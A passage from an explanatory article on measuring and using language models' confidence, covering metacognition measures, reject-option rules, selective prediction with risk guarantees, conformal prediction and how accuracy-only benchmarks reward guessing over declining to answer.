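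A model could also become cautious by switching some of its risky answers at random. GPT-5 could have reached the same 76% by switching about a sixth of them this way, but that would have cut its costly errors only from 3% to 2.5% and lowered d′. Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in d′ in most of the 27 comparisons across models and tasks. This suggests that the models mainly changed the answers for which they had the weakest evidence, and so used information about their likely errors without reporting it.

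DeepSeek and Mistral usually shifted in the right direction too, but by less. On the sentiment task, DeepSeek's c ranged only from 0.14 to 0.31. The warning made no significant difference in two cases: for Mistral with one answer on speech and writing, and for DeepSeek with one answer on missing words.

### Objections to the M-ratio

The M-ratio depends on the assumptions of signal detection theory, including normal distributions with equal spread. If a system's confidence tracks its accuracy better for "pay" than for "refuse", the system may be better at judging its "pay" decisions, or the evidence may vary more for one kind of claim. Maniscalco warns in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* that confidence ratings alone may not distinguish these explanations.

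The theory also assumes that difficulty is roughly constant, so the M-ratio does not solve the problem of mixing easy and hard questions. If all claims were equally difficult, an unbiased ideal observer with 80% accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.76. System D has an AUROC of 0.875, so it would appear to have more information about its errors than its accuracy allows.

The M-ratio does not completely remove the influence of skill either. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from experiments with people. In three datasets, he compared easy and hard versions of the same task, assuming that the difficulty of the images should not change how well people can judge their own answers. On the easy version, AUROC was higher by an average of 2.29 standard deviations and meta-d′ by 2.47. The M-ratio was lower by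 0.18, a slight over-correction. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, instead of dividing meta-d′ by d′, over-corrected more, with a drop of 0.58.

Rahnev found other weaknesses in the M-ratio. It rose somewhat when he recoded the ratings to make people look more confident overall, and it was unstable over time. Even with 400 trials per person, the agreement between a person's scores on different days was only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. The instability is a serious problem for studies that rank people, but less of a problem for a comparison of three models with at least 10,000 trials per task.

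A more basic limit is that d′ requires a choice between two options, which open questions such as "Who wrote this novel?" don't offer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that if a researcher labels the answers "right" and "wrong" and treats those labels as the two options, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper.

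### Measuring information directly

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes a measure that needs neither normal distributions nor a two-way choice. It is the amount by which knowing a decision's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the decision is right. If p is the probability that a decision is right, the uncertainty in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

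This is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 if the outcome is certain. Dayan's measure, meta-I, is the uncertainty before seeing the confidence minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

meta-I = h(a) − Σ wₖ h(aₖ)

Here a is overall accuracy, and wₖ and aₖ are the share and the accuracy of the decisions at each confidence level. All three systems in the running example start with h(0.8) = 0.722 bits of uncertainty. For System A, 0.547 bits remain on average, so meta-I is 0.175 bits, or 24% of the starting uncertainty. The percentage is 0% for System B and 100% for System C.

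Dayan prefers this measure partly because it reflects finer distinctions. An observer who can separate decisions that are 80% to 85% likely to be right from those that are 85% to 90% likely has more information than one who groups them together, but may not get a higher M-ratio.

Meta-I also has drawbacks. It doesn't depend on which confidence level goes with which outcome. If System C gave 0.99 to its right decisions and 1.00 to its wrong ones, it would still score 100%, but its AUROC would be 0. System D scores 45%, well above A, so mixing easy and impossible questions inflates this measure too. Meta-I also varies with skill, so Dayan suggests dividing it either by the initial uncertainty, as in the percentages above, or by the value an ideal observer with the same d′ would achieve. The second option again requires a two-way choice.

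Cacioli used the first option to study four small open models on factual questions, taking confidence from the probabilities of the words in each answer. On the TriviaQA question set, the models' confidence removed 15% to 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right. The most accurate model, Gemma-2, had the least informative confidence, and all four did worst on science and technology. AUROC, a simpler measure, ranked the models in the same order, so it would have been enough here.

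How the answers were graded mattered more than which measure was used. An earlier version of Cacioli's study ranked Mistral's confidence as the most informative and reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. But the automatic grader often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the grader was corrected, Mistral fell to third place, and the rankings by accuracy and by informativeness were no longer exact opposites. A later check by hand found that 18% of the answers the corrected grader still rejected were right.

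## Selective prediction: acting only when likely to be right

An office that knows its system's ECE and AUROC still has to decide which claims to send out without review. That depends on how likely each decision is to be right and on how much an error and a review each cost. Engineers call the choice to withhold a decision the reject option. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could reject a smudged letter and leave it to a person.

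### Chow's rule

Chow returned to the subject in 1970, in a paper that Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints. Suppose a wrong decision costs L, a deferred one costs r, and a right one costs nothing. If a decision has a probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Deferring costs r, whatever p is. Deferring is therefore cheaper whenever

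(1 − p) × L > r, or equivalently p < 1 − r/L

Under Chow's rule, if an error costs the benefits office 10 and a review costs 1, the system should act only when its confidence is at least 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. Acting at a confidence of 0.95 costs 0.5 on average, half the cost of a review, while acting at 0.70 costs 3. This assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the reviewer got 5% of the files wrong, deferring would cost 1.5 on average and the threshold would fall to 0.85.

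With a threshold of 0.90 and a perfect reviewer, the 1,000 claims cost:

| Policy | Claims sent without review | Errors among them | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Automate everything | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| System A | 600 | 30 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| System B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| System C, taken at its word | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
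| System C, recalibrated | 800 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

System B saves the office no money because its confidence of 0.80, though calibrated, puts every claim on the same side of the threshold. System C discriminates perfectly but costs the most, because its confidence of 0.99 on all 200 errors is above the threshold. If a lookup table replaces 0.99 with 0, C becomes the cheapest of the three. A threshold calculated from costs therefore requires confidence scores that are calibrated and that separate correct decisions from errors.

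According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which for the office would mean one for "pay" and another for "refuse".

Some errors in the probabilities do no harm, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability lies. The overconfident version of System A, which reports 0.997, 0.845 and 0.401, still sends out the same 600 claims and costs 700. But if a review cost 2, the threshold would be 0.80, and the overconfident version would also send out the 200 claims at 0.845, of which only 70% are right. Its total cost would be 1,300, compared with 1,100 for the calibrated version.

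Chow also showed that a calibrated system's error rate can be calculated from its rejections alone. As an operator lowers the threshold, each newly accepted group of decisions has an error rate of 1 minus its confidence. For System A, the overall error rate is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.20, which is correct, and nobody has to grade any decisions to find it. This mattered to makers of character readers, who could count rejected letters automatically but needed people to find the misread ones. The same calculation for System C gives an error rate of 0.2%, but the real rate is 20%. Chow therefore suggested also measuring the trade-off between errors and rejections directly. If the measured curve differs from the calculated one, the designer needs to revise their assumptions about the probabilities.

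### Targets instead of costs

Often nobody can say how many reviews it is worth doing to prevent one error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot, where someone would have to weigh handing control back to the driver against making a mistake. An operator can instead set a target for either selective risk, the error rate on the cases the system acts on, or coverage, the share of cases it acts on. The operator can cap the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage, perhaps because staff can review only 200 files, and minimize the risk.

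Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that costs, a risk target and a coverage target all lead to the same kind of rule. The system acts on every case above a threshold, declines every case below it, and may have to act on a random fraction of the cases exactly at the threshold. For instance, if the office sets System A a target risk of 10%, the 600 claims at 0.95 easily meet it, but adding all 200 claims at 0.70 would exceed it. Adding 150 of the 200 at random brings the expected errors to 75 in 750, which is exactly 10%.

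To apply either kind of target, the office needs the decisions ranked correctly by how likely they are to be right, and enough graded records to find the cutoff. The confidence numbers don't have to be probabilities, so System C can meet a target without recalibration.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Researchers draw it by ranking the decisions from most to least confident, accepting them in that order and calculating the error rate among the accepted decisions at each stage.

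| Coverage | Risk, System A | Risk, System B | Risk, System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% (30 in 600) | 20% | 0% |
| 80% | 11.25% (90 in 800) | 20% | 0% |
| 100% | 20% (200 in 1,000) | 20% | 20% |

A's curve is flat at 5% up to 60% coverage because the 600 claims in that range all have the same confidence, 0.95. Accepting fewer of them would not lower the risk, so no threshold can take A below 5%. Beyond 60% coverage, the curve climbs to 20%. B's curve is flat throughout, and C's stays at 0% until C has accepted all its correct claims.

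To summarize this curve in a single number, researchers usually use the area under it, or AURC. This is the average risk across all coverage levels, so lower is better. If ties are broken at random, A's AURC is 0.079, B's is 0.200 and C's is 0.021.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. For example, ten decisions, two of them wrong, could be ranked from most to least confident with the errors first and last, or with the errors fourth and fifth. The second ranking has a worse AUROC (0.375 against 0.5) but a better AURC (0.19 against 0.30). This is because AURC averages the risk across all levels of coverage, and the error at the top of the first ranking makes the risk 100% at 10% coverage, 50% at 20% and 33% at 30%.

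Their alternative, AUGRC, is the area under a different curve. It plots the share of all cases that the system both accepts and gets wrong, so the denominator no longer shrinks as coverage falls. AUGRC follows from AUROC and accuracy, a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

System A scores 0.1875 × 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.05, B scores 0.10, and C scores 0.02, the lowest possible value at 80% accuracy. So if an operator picked the coverage at random, an average of 5% of all claims would go out wrong with A, 10% with B and 2% with C. The formula also orders the two rankings of ten decisions correctly, giving 0.10 for the first and 0.12 for the second.

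The choice of measure affects published comparisons. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of computing confidence on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method scored better on AURC than a rival that was more accurate and better at ranking correct answers above errors. Many of the most confident errors turned out to be on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, so a few such pictures could determine which method scored best.

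AUGRC, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the decisions, so it can show a weakness that ECE misses. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested RLCR in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. RLCR trains a language model to state a confidence with each answer, and rewards it for correct answers and a good Brier score. On average over four sets of questions, RLCR improved the ECE of three small models but worsened their AUROC and AUGRC. For example, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.20, while its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.70. Yu and colleagues attribute this to RLCR having moved the models towards a nearly constant confidence, like System B's.

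The paper's own method rewards a correct answer for agreeing with the model's other attempts at the same question, and a wrong answer for disagreeing with them. Confidence is then measured by how much repeated answers agree. This modestly improved AUGRC in all three models, for example from 0.236 to 0.210 in Llama and from 0.276 to 0.260 in Qwen. The comparison with RLCR is not quite fair, because the new method used 16 answers per question and RLCR used one.

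### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Past records give only an estimate of a system's risk. If System A made 30 errors in 600 decisions at 0.95, the true error rate could be 5%, or it could be higher and the office could have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for luck:

1. Collect graded decisions that played no part in training the system, and sort them by confidence.
2. Choose a target risk and an acceptable probability, δ, that the guarantee will turn out false.
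3. Try a threshold. Count the m decisions that reach it and the k errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate b at which k or fewer errors in m decisions would occur with a probability of only δ.
5. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise try a higher one. Each new trial halves the remaining range.

The equation for the bound in step 4 is

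Σ (m choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summing from j = 0 to k

If the office had fixed the threshold at 0.95 in advance, 30 errors in 600 decisions and δ = 0.05 would give a bound b of 6.7%. Searching for a threshold gives it several chances to find a low error rate by luck, so the procedure divides δ among the trials. With 1,000 records there are ten trials, each with a δ of 0.005, and the bound rises to 7.8%. The office therefore could not guarantee an error rate of at most 5% from these records, even though it observed a rate of 5%. More records would bring the bound closer to the observed rate. With 300 errors in 6,000 decisions and a threshold fixed in advance, the bound would be about 5.5%.

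The procedure guarantees that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is no higher than the bound. The probability refers to the draw of the records, so at most one in twenty offices that followed the procedure with δ = 0.05 would get a bound that was too low. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states the same guarantee for software that labels data. The guarantee holds however poor the confidence scores are, but with System B the bound would stay above 20% at every threshold. It assumes that future cases come from the same population as the records, and it limits the average risk over accepted cases, not the risk in any single one.

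Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image-classification networks, with δ = 0.001. They set the thresholds on one half of the held-out images and measured risk on the other.

| Images | Target risk | Coverage | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1% | 79% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 5% | 45% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5% | 49% | 4.7% |

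The measured risk never exceeded the bound in any of the reported tests. Coverage varied widely because the guarantee limits only risk, and coverage depends on the network's accuracy and the quality of its confidence estimates. The CIFAR-10 network was already 93.5% accurate, so it had few errors to avoid.

### Conformal prediction

A system can also respond to doubt by naming several possible answers. Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose the company that handles damaged parcels wants sets that contain the right next step 90% of the time, and has 99 past cases with known answers that the model did not see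 in training:

1. For each past case, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with n cases and a permitted error rate of α, it is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new case, include every option whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

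If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For the parcel with probabilities of 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalating and 0.04 for asking for more information, the set is "refund or replacement".

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the 99 old scores. In 90 of those positions it is at or below the cut-off, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the right answer (or slightly more if there are ties). This proof doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate.

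But the sets are useless if the probabilities are poor. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of options, large enough to include the right one 90% of the time. The 90% is also an average over all cases, and the simple version above tends to include the right answer too rarely in hard groups of cases and too often in easy ones. A variant called adaptive prediction sets reduces this problem by adding options, from most to least probable, until their combined probability reaches a cut-off.

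An operator can use the sets for selective prediction by acting when a set has one option and deferring otherwise. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all sets, and single-option sets can be right less often than that. Sets that list every option always contain the right answer, so they raise the average and can offset single-option sets that fall below 90%.

### Database queries

Two applications from 2026 show how much coverage remains in difficult tasks. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) studied software that turns a question into a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered 800 questions from BIRD eight times each, and Richardson kept the most common query for each question. Of the chosen queries, 45% returned the same result as the reference query. *SALUS* found errors in about a third of the BIRD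 tasks it reviewed, so some of the queries were probably misjudged.

Richardson compared several sources of confidence. Checking whether the query ran and returned rows gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Agreement among the eight attempts reached 0.68. Two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each reached about 0.77 when they judged the queries. Combining their judgments gave an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.03. The combination helped because the two judges' scores were only moderately correlated.

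Richardson then chose thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The best combined score gave:

| Target risk | Questions answered | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% |

With a target error rate of 30%, the system left nearly three quarters of the questions unanswered, and about a quarter of its answers were still wrong. No threshold based on agreement among the eight attempts could meet any of the three targets, because the model was too often wrong even when all its attempts agreed. These thresholds came with no guarantee. When Richardson required a guarantee, with a δ of 0.1, only the 40% target was achievable, and coverage at that target dropped from 58% to 16%.

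Whether a 24% error rate is tolerable depends on how much an error costs compared with a review. If an error cost ten times as much, acting on all of that 27% would cost as much as 2.4 reviews per question, so having a person check them all would be cheaper. The results might suit an analyst who will notice most bad queries. They also reflect the model's low accuracy, since a model that is wrong more than half the time needs excellent confidence scores to produce a large group of safe answers.

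### Medical questions in Arabic and English

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Both models were heavily overconfident. Qwen gave its answers to 69% of the English questions more than 99% confidence, and a third of those answers were wrong. Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error.

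| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE before scaling | 0.386 | 0.486 | 0.242 | 0.309 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Risk at 100% coverage | 44% | 57% | 63% | 69% |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 39% | 54% | 62% | 68% |
| Risk at 20% coverage | 10% | 35% | 45% | 54% |
| Share of options in a 90% conformal set | 63% | 78% | 86% | 89% |

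After scaling, Qwen in English had the worst ECE of the four but by far the most useful confidence. Declining the 80% of questions it was least confident about cut its error rate from 44% to 10%. Jais in Arabic had a lower ECE, but more than half of its most confident fifth of answers were wrong. Its scaled confidence was close to its overall accuracy for nearly every question, much like System B's.

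The conformal sets contained the right answer at the intended rate, to within 0.6 percentage points, in all 24 settings that Mariya tried. For Jais in Arabic, the sets reached this rate by including 89% of the options on average, compared with the 90% required if options were selected at random. Two thirds of its sets included every option. Qwen's sets were smaller, and 23% of them in English contained a single answer. Those single answers were right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic, below the 90% that a user might have assumed.

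The English and Arabic questions come from different exams on different subjects, so the gap between the columns may not be due to language. Both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Choosing a measure

The three example systems now have a full set of results:

| Measure | A | B | C | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | Predicting errors when the system acts on everything |
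| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.198 | Checking whether to take a confidence at face value |
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.196 | Rewarding honest, informative probabilities with one number |
| AUROC | 0.8125 | 0.5 | 1 | Checking whether confidence separates errors from right decisions |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 11.25% | 20% | 0% | Choosing a system when review capacity is fixed |
| AUGRC | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | Comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold |
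| Cost at a threshold of 0.90 | 700 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Choosing a system when the costs are known |

C is the best system by AUROC, AUGRC and risk at 80% coverage, and the worst by ECE, Brier score and cost. An office with graded records can recalibrate C and reduce its cost to 200, so it should use the first three measures and choose C. An office that can't recalibrate should use the other three and choose A.

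Choosing a system by its average score can be a mistake even when the score measures ranking. System D, which is certain about 600 clear claims and guesses on 400 with missing documents, has an AUGRC of 0.04, which is better than A's. If the office can review 400 claims, D is the better choice because it makes no errors among the 600 it sends out, while A makes 30. If the office can review only 200, A is better, as the earlier comparison of the two showed. An office that knows how many claims it can review should compare the systems' risk at that coverage.

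## Scoring systems that may decline to answer

The benefits office can set a threshold because it sees a confidence number for each claim. A person who asks a chatbot a question usually sees only the reply, so the model itself has to choose between answering and saying "I don't know". Developers influence that choice in training, and they judge the result largely by test scores. Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and a missing one.

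### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no answer. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, while declining earns none. Guessing is therefore the better policy whenever p is above zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer key. They argue that it helps explain why models still state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give "I don't know" partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

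OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, whose grader records missing answers separately from wrong ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

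The argument shows which policy earns the most points, but not how strongly test scores influence developers. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model was less accurate on this test, so developers can resist the incentive.

### Where the false answers come from

A language model first learns to imitate a huge body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about pretraining that links how often a model generates errors to how badly it separates valid statements from invalid ones.

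Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that its output belongs to E. To measure classification, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. Nobody asks the model which are valid. A statement counts as "valid" if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, and as "invalid" otherwise. If errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of statements that this rule misclassifies (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

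err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's output and the training text fall among the statements that the rule calls "valid". The bound follows from the rule's two kinds of mistake:

1. The rule accepts some errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them at least as often as random picks from E would include them.
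2. The rule rejects some valid statements. If they make up a share s of the training text, the model's output falls among the rejected statements with a probability of at least s − δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest must be errors.
3. The two halves of the test are the same size, so errᵢᵢᵥ is the average of the share of errors accepted and the share of valid statements rejected. Doubling errᵢᵢᵥ gives the two shares added together.

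In a version of the theorem for questions and answers, the middle term is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of errors. For a birthday, the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", and the errors are the other 364 dates, so the term is only about 0.5%. If the rule misclassifies 20% of statements about birthdays and δ is close to zero, at least 39% of the model's answers about birthdays must be false. A model produces few misspellings because spelling follows patterns it can learn, but birthdays follow no such patterns.

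For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate from the training data alone. They define a singleton as a question that is answered exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate as the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how likely the next one is to be new. A model has no basis for giving an unseen person's birthday, but if it imitates its training text well, it will state a date about as readily as that text does.

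The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is again the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the correction terms lower the 20% to about 18%. With one million examples, they lower it to less than 8%, so the simple version of the result applies only to large datasets.

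Both results assume error-free training text and questions that resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The singleton result also assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers. This can make the bound too high for real facts, because a model may be able to infer a fact it never saw from facts it did see.

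The theorem's remaining condition is a small δ. Pretraining tends to produce one, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling some of its probabilities. Post-training does not have to keep δ small. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would imitate ordinary text badly. The theorem therefore does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished system.

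### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for errors and tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so better than declining, whenever p exceeds the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

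The threshold is another form of Chow's rule. A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 0.90, as did an error that counted ten times as much as a review. Kalai and colleagues instead choose the threshold t first and derive the penalty from it. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although their 2025 text prints it as 2.

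If the three example systems answered 1,000 questions with the same results as on their benefit claims, they would score:

| Penalty | Threshold | A, answering everything | A, using the threshold | B, using the threshold | C, using the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 600 | 620 | 600 | 600 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 200 | 480 | 200 | 200 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1,000 | 300 | 0 | −1,000 |

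Without a penalty, all three score the same. As the penalty rises, System A gains more from declining its doubtful questions. System B can only answer everything or nothing. System C never declines because even its errors have a confidence of 0.99, but after recalibration it would score 800 at every penalty.

Kalai and colleagues say a model has "behavioral calibration" if it declines to answer exactly when its chance of being right is below the stated threshold. A tester can check for this by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence number.

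### An experiment with four models

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, a later version of this work published in *Nature* in April 2026, adds an experiment on the full set of SimpleQA questions. The researchers' code guide, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists the models as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the penalties as 0, 1, 3 and 9. In one condition, the prompt stated the scoring system. In the other, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers scored the same answers at each penalty.

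They also tried to reduce hallucinations with a simple consistency check, which asks the model each question twice and replies "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. The check lowered scores under plain accuracy but raised them when scoring included stated penalties for wrong answers.

The check could not have helped under plain accuracy, because it only replaces answers with non-answers, and some of the answers it removes are right. Suppose the two answers disagree on 300 of 1,000 questions, and the first answer was right on 100 of those. The check then loses 100 points for right answers, but avoids losing 200 points if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, or 600 if it is 3. A developer who adopted the check would therefore reduce false answers but fall in an accuracy ranking. This is better evidence for the argument about incentives than the theorem, because it concerns a real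 method that developers could use.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have beaten them. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models answered too often for these penalties, because a model with accurate estimates of its chance of being right on each question, answering only when that chance met the threshold, would have an expected score of at least zero.

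The check finds only errors that change between attempts. In Richardson's study of database queries, GPT-4o-mini was often wrong even when all eight of its attempts agreed. Developers have released newer models since the experiment, so its scores do not describe the best systems of December 2026.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that already deducts points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The model answers from memory. A second model grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct. With the letters standing for the number of replies of each kind, the three measures are:

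Accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so it runs from −100 to 100, and answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. Models were told in the paper's prompt that admitting ignorance was better than getting the answer wrong, but they were not told the penalty. A model that answered only when it was 90% sure would have followed that instruction and lost points by doing so.

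The hallucination rate leaves right answers out of the denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how many of its answers are wrong. System A shows how far the three measures can diverge:

| System A's policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 60 | 100% |
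| Decline at 0.45 | 710 | 90 | 200 | 71% | 62 | 31% |
| Decline at 0.45 and 0.70 | 570 | 30 | 400 | 57% | 54 | 7% |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A different policy scores best on each measure, although A's confidence is equally informative under every policy. A ranking of models therefore depends on how readily each one answers, as well as how many questions it can answer correctly and how well its confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

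When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 was right on 39% of the questions, but its hallucination rate of 81% gave it a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on only 16%, but its hallucination rate of 26% gave it a higher net score of about −6. Soon afterwards, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a score of 13, mainly because it was more accurate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

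The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new set. Even so, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leading in December 2026 with a net score of 67, which suggests that the best models have improved a great deal in a year.

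Fable 5.2 also had the highest accuracy, 79%. Subtracting 67 from 79 gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 12 out of the 21 questions it did not get right, or 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

The gap between 57% and 4% overstates the difference in wrong answers. At its rate, Carbon gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, a third as many as Fable. But Carbon's net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 64, so its accuracy was at most about 66%. Fable gave at least 13 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also at least 8 more wrong ones.

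A model can also have a low hallucination rate and still be unreliable. A weak model might answer 20 of 100 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly, and decline the other 68. Its hallucination rate would be 15%, far below Fable's, though it would give the same number of wrong answers. About 38% of its answers would be wrong, compared with about 13% of Fable's. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current list, at 8%. OpenAI's post explains why small models may do well on this measure. A model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model with some ability has to work out whether it is enough to answer the question.

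### Objections and replies

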